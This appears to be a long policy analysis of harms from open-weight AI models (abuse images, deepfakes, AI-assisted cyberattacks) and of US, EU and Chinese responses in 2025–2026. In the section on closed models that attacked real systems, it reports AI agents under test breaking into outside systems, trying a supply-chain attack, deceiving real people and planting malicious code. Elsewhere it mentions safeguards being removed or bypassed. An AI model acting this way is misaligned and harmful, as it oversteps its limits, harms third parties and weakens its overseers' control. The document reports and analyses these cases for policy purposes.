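US figures are much larger but are weaker evidence of AI misuse. Reports linked to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, according to NCMEC, the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Amazon submitted 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, which NCMEC says concerned possible abuse images in the data used to train AI. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law at Stanford University, says that all 380,000 of Amazon's reports from the first half of 2025 flagged known images of real victims, and none flagged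 AI-generated material.

Just over 7,000 of the other reports in 2025 involved users who had generated or possessed AI-made abuse images, and more than 30,000 involved attempts to generate them. Most reports like these have to come from companies that can see what their customers do, so an offender who runs a downloaded model at home might never appear in the figures.

### Intimate images of adults

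People used Photoshop and other tools to fake intimate images before open foundation models existed. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) describes DeepFaceLab, a program that swaps one person's face for another's. Its creators also built a website for the results, and the site had more than a billion views by 2023. Such tools took considerable skill to use.

Two newer image generators, released four months apart in 2022, allow a rough comparison of closed and open release. OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 on its own servers, removed sexual images from its training data, and filtered requests and results. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion on data that included pornography and some child abuse images, then published the weights with a filter that users could switch off. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found no evidence that people had used DALL-E 2 on a large scale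 to make intimate images of particular people. Communities devoted to making such images with Stable Diffusion formed within months.

The two models differed in training data as well as openness, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from publishing the weights. Differences among open models suggest that openness is not the only cause. Kamachee and colleagues searched Reddit, the model-sharing site Civitai and an archive of Civitai's models for ten popular open video models. The table gives five models' shares of the search results in non-sexual and sexual categories.

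| Open video model | Reddit, non-sexual | Reddit, sexual | Civitai and archive, non-sexual | Civitai and archive, sexual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 16% | 40% | 41% | 62% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 24% | 46% | 9% | 8% |
| HunyuanVideo | 9% | 6% | 24% | 16% |
| LTX-Video | 11% | 0.5% | 3% | 6% |
| Mochi 1 | 4% | 0.2% | 14% | 0.7% |

Alibaba's Wan has a much larger share of the sexual results than of the rest, while Mochi 1 hardly appears in the sexual results, which suggests that openness alone does not determine misuse. Kamachee and colleagues argue that developers can reduce misuse by filtering training data and adding safeguards before release. That is plausible, but image quality and fashion also affect which models people choose, and the search results cover sexual content in general, not only images made without consent.

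Wan also shows the risk of relying on filters. Its developers reported removing inappropriate material from the training data, but users fine-tuned the model to produce it anyway. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) studied such misuse on a board of the website 4chan where people request fake sexual images and others make them. Over 41 days from late January 2026, they identified 15,902 images and 8,203 videos. They excluded photographs in which only the clothing had been altered, then used software to estimate which model made each item. The software attributed about 42% of the remaining images to the Stable Diffusion family and 67% of the videos to Wan.

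Those shares are estimates, because the software ranks likely models and Cui and colleagues accepted the top-ranked one. An image also doesn't show whether somebody ran the model at home or used a website. But links that users posted on the board support the finding that open models dominate. Cui and colleagues collected 4,216 links to fine-tuned models, including 864 explicit ones, each designed to depict a particular person. Nearly all the explicit models were available from a single archive. On that archive, 63% of the models had been deleted at least once from the site that first hosted them but could still be downloaded.

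Non-celebrities made up 56% of the people depicted, compared with 5% in earlier studies. Cui and colleagues attribute the change partly to newer tools that need only one photograph of the victim. The comparison probably exaggerates the change, because one of the main sites in the earlier research allowed only depictions of celebrities. Still, these tools put almost anyone at risk, including a user's classmates and former partners.

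### Millions of images from a hosted model

Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, produced an estimated 3 million sexualised images between 29 December 2025 and 9 January 2026, without anyone downloading a model. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made in that period. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the centre classed 12,995 of the sample, or 65%, as sexualised, and the estimate applies that share to the total. The centre's estimate of 23,000 images of children is less certain, because it implies that the sample contained only about 100.

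These figures can't be compared directly with those from 4chan, because the Grok estimate covers a broad category of sexualised images across a whole service, while the 4chan study covers explicit images on one board. But the Grok case shows that keeping a model on a company's servers doesn't protect people if the company permits the abuse. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, notes that restrictions came only after widespread harm and public outcry.

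X restricted the feature on 14 January, but the separate Grok app reportedly still produced such images, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. xAI could have changed the app too, whereas a developer cannot change a fine-tuned copy of Stable Diffusion on someone else's computer. For intimate images, openness therefore adds harm mainly by letting people make models of particular victims, which are then almost impossible to withdraw. Restricting open models would not stop abuse through hosted services.

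### Cyberattacks since September 2026

The evidence on cyberattacks is more recent and less specific. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) discusses attackers' use of "agentic offensive frameworks", software originally intended for authorised security testing that lets an AI model search for weaknesses and exploit them with little supervision. Faisal's *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (2026) adds that some attacks caused downtime and others gave intruders a foothold for further activity.

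According to the NCSC, attacks became cheaper largely because these frameworks were widely available "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell access to hosted models without the developer's permission. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes this finding but gives no figures for how many attackers used each source. Open models therefore have a documented role in the rise, but nobody has published a measure of how large that role is.

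The marginal risk of open models depends on how easily the same attackers could have bought resold access to closed ones. If developers of closed models get better at detecting and shutting down resold accounts, more attackers will depend on open models, and the harm that openness adds will rise even if the models themselves stay the same.

The NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses were new and that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The AI agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new abilities. But the frameworks worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly, learned from failures and cost little to run at scale, which gave attackers an advantage. The frameworks were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that future versions might be stealthier.

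This supports better basic security as a response, whatever model an attacker uses. The added harm may still not be small, because an AI agent can find in minutes an old password or unprotected server that might have been exposed for years without anyone noticing.

Three weeks earlier, on 3 November, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that AI was uncovering many more software flaws but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting them. The NCSC later dated its "marked rise" to September. The two statements cover slightly different things, but they suggest that official accounts of attacks can lag events by weeks or months. A government that waits for such an account before acting on an open release will usually find the models already in wide use.

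### Closed models that attacked real systems

Some of the most alarming cyber incidents of 2026 involved closed models that companies or governments were testing. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. Anthropic reported in September that Claude models had entered real outside systems in four cases (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*). The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

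The UK AI Security Institute had a similar incident in its tests of Claude Mythos 5. UKTN's *NCSC concerned over unsanctioned actions of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that AI agents tried to attack a software supply chain, deceive real people and plant malicious code. The institute said that harm can come from capable agents in internal research as well as from deliberate misuse of public models. The testers had not restricted the agents' access to the open internet, according to *Cyber roundup* from the accountancy body ICAEW. Human review and good security practice limited the damage.

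None of these incidents required published weights, so they are not evidence that openness causes harm. Counting them as "AI attacks" alongside the NCSC's cases would make a restriction on open models look more useful than it is. They are not evidence that open models are safer either, since a capable open model with the same access might behave in the same way. The testers could reconstruct what happened from logs, but a hobbyist might not notice that a downloaded model had entered a stranger's server, and would have little reason to report it.

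### Defensive use

The best-documented defensive use of an open model is Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to analyse the July intrusion after hosted models had refused to help. The benefit was real, but this is a single case, reported by a company whose business depends on open models. US restrictions on the best American models gave other security teams a similar reason to use open ones, but that does not show that any of them did.

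Open models have also helped people find software flaws. Epoch AI's experiment with GLM-5.3 exposed a previously unknown weakness in Firefox, which Mozilla then fixed. The recorded totals for closed models are far larger. Partners given access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws. The difference probably reflects both the models' abilities and record-keeping, because Anthropic ran an organised programme and published the total, while nobody collects the results of every security team that runs an open model privately.

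Overall, AI appears to contribute a great deal to defence. Martin reports that major technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux project fixed more than a thousand in one month. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, says AI is helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. Martin's figures do not separate flaws found with open models from those found with closed ones, or even from those found without AI.

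Finding flaws also takes human work. *When AI leaves the lab* describes UK government teams that used AI to check their own software. One team passed its public code through six AI stages, each of which challenged the previous stage's conclusions. The system lowered the severity of one finding after it discovered a backup mechanism. A team member still checked every line and dealt with the false alarms.

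### What incident records miss

Developers of closed models can publish the misuse they find in their logs and the accounts they ban, but a developer has no such records for a model that people download and run themselves. This difference can badly distort comparisons of misuse between open and closed models.

Suppose criminals carry out 1,000 attacks with closed models and 1,000 with downloaded open models. If investigators identify the model in 20% of the first group and 2% of the second, the records will contain 200 attacks with closed models and 20 with open ones. Closed models would appear ten times as dangerous, even though both had enabled the same number of attacks. These identification rates are invented, and no one knows the real ones.

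Even careful investigators who recognise the framework behind an attack may not learn which model it used. Artex, for example, is the framework the NCSC saw most often, and it was reportedly used in an October attack on the European Commission. This kind of framework can work with an open model or with resold access to a closed one, and the victim's systems record the intruder's commands but not necessarily the model that generated them.

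Successful defence is even harder to count. When a company fixes a flaw before anyone exploits it, there is no incident to record. A count of repaired flaws can overstate the harm prevented, because some might never have led to an attack, or understate it, because one repair to widely used software can protect millions of people. The ratio of recorded attacks to recorded repairs is therefore very weak evidence of whether open models help attackers or defenders more.

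These gaps matter less for sexual images, where the image is both the harm and evidence, and where offenders openly discuss their tools. The victim of a fraudulent email, by contrast, is unlikely to know whether a model wrote it, and the police have little reason to find out which one. The lack of clear evidence that open models have increased fraud is therefore only weak evidence that they have not. Incident records are even less useful for biological attacks, which are too rare for counts to reveal much.

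## What governments have done, and what followed

Governments have had to set policy on open models using such incomplete records. Most of their decisions since 2024 have not restricted published weights. The harshest measure so far, a US order of June 2026, took two closed models offline.

### Washington chooses monitoring

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, published the assessment that the Biden administration had ordered in October 2023. NTIA advised the government to monitor the risks of powerful open models but not to restrict the publication of their weights for the time being.

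NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a chapter of its assessment, compares restriction with monitoring and with promoting openness. Restriction might make biological weapons harder to develop, but the evidence was thin. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told NTIA that no study had yet measured how much a model trained on virology papers would add to the risk. NTIA weighed this uncertain benefit against slower safety research and the possible loss of investment to other countries, whose own open models would still pose the risk.

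NTIA also saw that a badly written rule could miss models used to cause harm. The assessment covered models with at least 10 billion weights, but people were making child abuse images with much smaller ones. Some commenters argued that the US Constitution protects publishing weights as speech, but the law professor Alan Rozenshtein disputed this.

Monitoring requires the government to hire experts in each field of risk and companies to hand over information. The Commerce Department has since done some of this monitoring through CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. NTIA also wanted the government to be able to respond to a dangerous model, but there is less sign that it can. GLM-5.3 was already available for anyone to download when government testers identified it as the best open-weight model at hacking.

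### California tries liability, then disclosure

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers who spent more than $100 million on training a model to write a safety plan, take reasonable care to avoid catastrophic harm and be able to shut the model down. Supporters of open models objected that nobody can shut down a downloaded copy. Legislators then limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, but a developer could still have faced a lawsuit over a copy that someone else had cheaply modified.

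Newsom objected that the bill's rules applied to models based on their cost and size, when a smaller model could be just as dangerous. Three months later, DeepSeek published its V3 model and put the cost of the final training run at $5.6 million. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, but a $100 million threshold would probably soon have missed some capable models.

In September 2025, Newsom signed a different law, SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers of the most advanced models must publish a safety framework, report on each new model when they release it, and tell the state about serious incidents. The law makes no exception for open models, but their developers can comply because it doesn't require them to control other people's copies. New York passed a similar law. The law firm Pillsbury reports that a bipartisan draft in Congress in June 2026 would temporarily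 override some state AI laws.

According to Axios' *Scoop* (September 2026), the state laws did not cover what happened when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

### An export rule that never took effect, and a plan to promote openness

In January 2025, during its last week in office, the Biden administration issued an export rule intended to keep the most powerful models away from rivals such as China. Companies would have needed a licence to send the weights of certain closed models abroad. The rule exempted published weights because the Commerce Department judged that their benefits "currently" outweighed their risks. It also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one, since a rival could download something better. As open models improved, the rule would have covered fewer closed models.

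The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. The rule therefore provides no evidence about the effects of controlling weights or exempting open ones.

On 23 July 2025, the administration published its AI Action Plan. *White House Launches AI Action Plan and Executive Orders* (2025), a summary by the law firm Wiley, lists the plan's main aims as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The plan went further than NTIA had, encouraging open models as well as tolerating them. It left developers to decide whether to publish their models and promised to improve access to computing power for start-ups and researchers. It argued for open models largely on strategic grounds, since American ones could become the standard that businesses and researchers worldwide build on.

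That had not happened by November 2026, when the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint investigation finding that the United States still lacked an open-weight model that could compete with Chinese ones on price and performance. American open models might have been even further behind without the plan, so this finding doesn't prove that the plan had no effect.

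While it was promoting open models in public, the administration was privately considering restrictions on Chinese ones. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* describes four ideas from 2025:

- adding Chinese AI companies to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist
- an official warning about Chinese AI companies
- an order allowing US companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches
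- new rules based on the department's powers over supply chains

Officials who worried about harming innovation stopped all four.

### Europe's waiver and where it ends

The European Union's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers must normally prepare technical documentation for regulators and give information to the companies that build on their models. *Unlocking the Weights*, a guide by the law firm Cooley, explains that the Act waives these duties for open-source models. Their developers must still have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data.

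The waiver applies only if the licence is open. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it requires a separate commercial agreement for some uses or restricts use above a certain number of users. Kimi K3's licence would probably not qualify, because it requires large hosting companies to sign an agreement with Moonshot.

A model also loses the waiver if the EU considers it a systemic risk, meaning its abilities could cause serious, large-scale harm. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can designate others. The developer must then provide the documentation, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

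The threshold is a rough guide to what a model can do. Training takes about six operations per active weight per token, so DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion active weights and 14.8 trillion training tokens, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model had broadly similar abilities but took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the threshold. Kimi K3, with 104 billion active weights, would pass the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens.

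Some of the duties also fit open models badly. Protecting weights from theft achieves little once anyone can download them, and a developer that can't see how people use a model will struggle to report incidents. Most of the protection for an open model has to come from testing and reducing risks before release. If the EU enforces the duties to test and reduce risks, it will require something that US federal law does not require for any model, open or closed.

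### June 2026: two closed models go offline

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order on advanced AI after rejecting an earlier draft in May. He had told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of the US lead over China, according to PBS. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), also opposes "overly burdensome regulation". It allows developers to volunteer to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. The order cannot be used to create a mandatory licence, according to a clause quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

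Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no quick way to identify foreign users, so it switched off both models for everyone.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the two sides disagreed about the evidence. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that amounted to a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and exposed only a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. The department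 published no test results that would let outsiders decide between these accounts.

The legal basis was also new. The law firm Mayer Brown notes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the department had advised companies for years that using software over the internet was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued.

The department partly relaxed the order on 26 June and withdrew it on 30 June, after the models had been offline for 18 days. According to DW, the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

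The order showed that a government can have a closed model withdrawn within hours. If Anthropic had published the weights, every downloaded copy would have kept working despite the order. With no public standard governing this power, customers everywhere lost two models over a flaw whose seriousness is still disputed. Nobody has shown whether the shutdown prevented any attacks.

### Kimi K3 revives the idea of a ban

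Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 on 16 July, and within days US officials were again considering restrictions on Chinese open models. Axios reported that the balance inside the administration had shifted towards restrictions since 2025, because some opponents had left and fears about cybersecurity had grown. A New York Times investigation, summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, found that the White House chief of staff and the treasury and commerce secretaries had spent weeks debating responses. These included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on US cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers.

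In public, officials mostly accused Moonshot of theft. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said the company had secretly distilled Anthropic's Fable on a large scale. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* reports that he defended ordinary distillation and open models in the same statement, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table" for companies whose conduct amounted to theft. China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

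Theft and danger are separate reasons to restrict a model. A company could illegally distil a closed model and end up with a harmless one, or build a dangerous model without copying anyone. British and American government testers found K3 far behind the leading US models at hacking, so the safety evidence available that week did not make it look like an emergency. Sanctions might have deterred future distillation, but they could not have removed K3's weights from circulation after Moonshot published them.

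The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, though Amodei denies that Anthropic ever sought a ban on open models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta lobbied against restrictions, partly through the open letter of 24 July. The administration then backed away from restrictions and turned to making American models more competitive.

Industry objections probably contributed to the administration's retreat from a ban, but they may not have been the only reason. President Xi was due to visit in September, and industry officials did not expect harsh measures before then. The administration did not publish an assessment of how a ban would have affected attackers or American businesses, so its retreat is weak evidence of whether a ban would have worked.

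### A voluntary review that leaves out open models

On 4 August, the White House showed AI companies the review process that the June order had called for. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that day that the process covers closed models that have the most advanced abilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. The process excludes open models, and its text states that nothing in it restricts them after release. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials were considering whether to include them later.

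The administration decided not to publish the framework. Fortune (2026) reported that much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered or which "trusted partners" would get early access. In September, companies were still asking how to approach the government and who would examine their models.

The framework could never have done much about Chinese models, because it depends on developers who want good relations with the US government. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* quotes Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, as saying it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". But this doesn't explain why the framework leaves out American open models, since Amazon, Nvidia and OpenAI all publish weights and could volunteer them for review.

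Leaving open models out of pre-release testing is hard to defend on safety grounds, because such tests matter most when the developer can't withdraw the model afterwards. One possible defence is that open models trail closed ones, so the government will already have tested a closed model with similar abilities and will have some warning of what open models will soon be able to do. But tests of closed models don't show how easily people can remove a particular open model's safeguards, and they would no longer give warning if an open model took the lead.

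Kyle Chan of Brookings thought the administration seemed to fear an oligopoly of closed AI companies more than Chinese competition. If so, it accepted some risk from open models to limit the power of a few American companies. That is a legitimate choice between public interests, though officials have not explained it that way.

### September to December 2026

The measures that followed were narrower than a ban. On 8 September, US security agencies warned of large-scale distillation by Chinese companies and advised American developers on how to resist it, according to China's reply in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). The warning considered in 2025 would have discouraged American companies from using Chinese models at all.

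Congress was considering a bill to promote US open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). An earlier House bill, introduced in July after the Hugging Face intrusion, would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). A power to shut models down would work much better on closed models than on open ones.

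According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026), by mid-October the US government had not blacklisted any Chinese developer over distillation. Meanwhile, American developers had begun to protect themselves. Anthropic, for example, stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which made it harder to extract Claude's reasoning for training other models.

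Blacklisting Z.ai may have done less than its supporters hoped. The company has been on the Entity List since January 2025, under its earlier name, Zhipu. It still published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and American companies still used them, including Hugging Face when it investigated the July break-in. The listing may have made advanced chips harder for Z.ai to get, but the Entity List mainly restricts what Americans can sell to a company, not what they can download from it.

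In their November investigation, the House committees made the fullest official case against relying on Chinese open models. According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the committees examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere (the company behind Cursor), which used the models for customer assistance, coding and inventory. The committees compared the models to telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which became so widespread that Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

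The comparison is weak for companies that rent a Chinese model and can easily switch, but stronger for those that have built a fine-tuned one into their products. The committees also point out that a renamed copy can be very hard to trace.

The committees also cited a series of attacks in late September and early October, when an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Unlike most incident records, the record of these attacks identifies the model used, but it doesn't show whether the attacker would have failed without that model.

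Even so, the five headings in the committees' recommendations do not include a ban. They cover building an American alternative, finding out which models companies use, sharing information about threats, penalising illicit distillation, and setting lasting rules with allies.

### China puts a checkpoint before release

China has supported open weights partly because it is short of computing power. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, quotes DeepSeek's founder as telling investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of the computing power of the United States. The estimates that Gomes cites imply about 20%.

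In July, Chinese officials discussed limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, possibly including open ones, according to Reuters reporting cited by RANE (2026). On 16 October, the government published a draft that would add 40 technologies to its export control list, 23 of them in AI. It would ban exports of 14 and restrict the other 26. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the ban would include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. The draft targets the strongest models and agents, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026).

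The commerce ministry said it wanted to protect national security and prevent misuse, including by AI systems that write malicious software on their own. But the draft does not cover access through websites, apps or APIs, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A foreigner could therefore keep using a controlled model on a Chinese company's servers, where the company can monitor use and charge for it.

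Under the draft, technology that is already public, including through open-source release, would be outside the controls, so the government would have no further control over a model's weights once they were published. A developer would have to deal with the government before publishing the weights of a controlled model. For new releases, China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) reports automatic licences for "eligible" exports, including open-source ones.

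A temporary requirement to register certain exports took effect the day the government published the draft. Six days later, a social media account linked to Chinese state television posted that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered to publish models and license them abroad. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews, explains that foreigners could already use DeepSeek, so the registrations covered the transfer of the technology itself.

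So far, the controls have not stopped the strongest Chinese models from being open. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, while the draft was still under discussion. Foreign businesses that depend on Chinese models still have a new reason to worry, because the government could later grant licences less automatically.

### Comparing the rules, and looking for their effects

The table shows what each set of rules would require of a developer that wanted to publish an open model about as capable as Kimi K3.1 Pro. It assumes that the rules apply to the developer and, for the EU, that the model counts as a systemic risk.

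| Rules | Before the weights are public | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| US federal review, as reported | Nothing | Nothing |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model | Report serious incidents |
| EU AI Act | Test the model, reduce risks and document both | Keep assessing risks and report serious incidents |
| China's draft | Obtain a licence if the model contains controlled technology, automatic in eligible cases | Nothing under the export controls |

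The United States and China have taken opposite approaches to online access and open weights. In June, the US government treated online access to a closed model as an export, and in August it left open weights out of its review. China's draft exempts online access and requires a check before weights are released. Each approach suits its country's industry to some extent, since the leading American companies sell access to closed models, and Chinese companies have gained foreign users through open ones. Neither approach puts the strictest checks on the releases that are most dangerous and hardest to reverse.

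No government appears to have published an evaluation of how any of these measures affected innovation or safety. Several never took effect, and others are too recent or too secret for outsiders to assess.

The June shutdown is the best opportunity to measure an effect on innovation, because it was sudden and its causes were unrelated to customers' needs. Monthly data are too coarse for this. Open models' share of tokens at Vercel, for example, was rising both before and after the shutdown. Daily records from a hosting service could show whether Fable's users moved to open models or to other closed ones during those 18 days, and whether they came back.

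Vercel's figures also show that American businesses kept adopting open models in August, despite July's talk of a ban. But adoption might have grown even faster without the threat.

Effects on safety are harder to measure by comparing countries. If an EU rule made European developers test open models more carefully, an attacker in Europe could still download a less careful developer's model from elsewhere. Attacks might then be equally common in Europe and the United States even if the rule had made each European model safer. Researchers would learn more by comparing models, for example by checking whether those subject to the EU's systemic-risk duties are harder to misuse than similar models that are not.

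None of these governments has yet blocked the release of an open model because it was too dangerous, so nobody has observed the downsides of doing so or how much harm it would prevent. China could provide the first case if it refused a licence for a leading model. Researchers could then see whether foreign users switched to an American open model, paid for a closed one or stayed with an older Chinese version.

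## Proposals for targeted rules, and the evidence each would need

A government can reduce the harm from open models without blocking any of them. In the policy brief *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) look for the step where each misuse is easiest to stop, which is often downstream of the model. Spreading disinformation is harder than writing it, and social media platforms control its spread. Scam emails often do their damage through malware, which email services and browsers can block. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon still needs materials and a laboratory.

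The argument is strongest where a model helps with only one step of many. It has weakened for hacking since 2023 because an AI agent can now carry out a whole attack.

### Duties that only some developers can meet

In *Considerations for governing open foundation models* (*Science*, 2024), Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues warn that rules can burden open developers more than closed ones even when the rules mention neither. Suppose a law requires every developer to prevent people from using its model for fraud. A closed developer can look for suspicious requests and close accounts. An open developer sees no requests and has no accounts to close, so it can comply only by not publishing the model.

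A duty to watermark AI-generated text creates the same problem, because current watermarks for language models do not survive fine-tuning. Copyright law can also penalise openness, because writers and artists can more easily find their work and sue when a developer publishes its training data than when it keeps the data secret. Bommasani and colleagues therefore think compulsory disclosure of training data may sometimes help.

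California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to protect their models against misuse or modification for certain harmful purposes, according to Tech Policy Press. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* concluded that the bill could discourage open releases of large models, and that this would make sense only if large models were extremely dangerous.

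LawAI, a legal research organisation, defends strict liability, under which developers pay for harm even if they were not careless. It argues that a model that does more good than harm should still be profitable, and that without liability developers push the cost of harm onto others.

Liability works better for closed models. Suppose a model brings society $100 million in benefits and causes $10 million of harm. A closed developer that earns $30 million from it can pay for the harm and keep $20 million. An open developer gives most of the benefit away and might earn only $2 million, so it would lose $8 million by publishing. If it held the model back, society would lose $90 million in net benefits. If the harm were $200 million, liability would rightly deter both developers, though they might be unable to pay if the harm occurred.

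Liability is still among the proposals. In October 2026 a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*, an essay, suggests aiming each rule at whoever controls the decision in question, as car makers must meet safety standards and drivers must pass a test. An open developer controls the training and the decision to publish, while hosts and users control what happens next. The main proposals in the table act at different points in this chain.

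| Proposal | Main risk it addresses | Who pays | Likeliest way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Hacking, biological weapons, loss of control over AI | Developers, or taxpayers if a public body does the tests | Publishing from another country |
| Duties on hosts and clouds | Misuse on rented machines | Hosting companies and their customers | Offshore hosts or private hardware |
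| Tiered release | Misuse of models too dangerous for everyone to download | Developers, who must vet users and run secure systems | A vetted user leaks the weights |
| Antitrust safe harbour | Theft of American models and dependence on Chinese ones | Closed developers, through lost sales | Publishing only weak models |
| Controls on chips and distillation | Fast progress by developers in rival countries | Chip makers and closed developers | Smuggling, foreign data centres and resold accounts |
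| Defences outside AI | Attacks that use any model | Governments, DNA suppliers and software makers | Suppliers that do not screen, and unpatched systems |

### Testing capable models before release

Like Anthropic, OpenAI wants mandatory safety tests. It asked Congress for national rules requiring independent assessment and tests before deployment, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

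By early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for targeted rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a Commerce Department regulator to oversee tests, and would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model is released. None of the three would override stronger state laws, unlike the Senate draft that Stan (2026) described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

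MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that such tests should include open models, and uses Meta as an example. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a contractor's error and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy argues that this plan is no reason to exempt the new version from tests.

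Users can remove an open model's safeguards, so a common objection is that testing them is pointless. MacCarthy describes a researcher who asked a Chinese model without safeguards how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic. The model answered, though the example doesn't show that the answer would have worked. MacCarthy replies that people can remove closed models' safeguards too. However, the developer of a closed model can still repair it or close the user's account. It would be better to answer the objection by testing the model an attacker would have, as OpenAI did when it retrained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible. Refusals that anyone can remove would then not help a model pass.

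Initial tests need not cost much. At the prices the UK AI Security Institute reported for GLM-5.2, 350 attempts at short hacking tasks and ten attacks on a simulated network would cost about $2,600 in computing. Laboratory trials and staff would cost far more. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* estimates that $60 million a year would give CAISI enough capacity for regular evaluations.

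Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* describes two alternatives to having government staff do all the testing. One is an industry body under government supervision, like the one that oversees US stockbrokers. The other is a network of private auditors vetted by CAISI. An industry body might recruit experts faster, but closed developers could dominate it. Critics already fear that safety rules will entrench the largest companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

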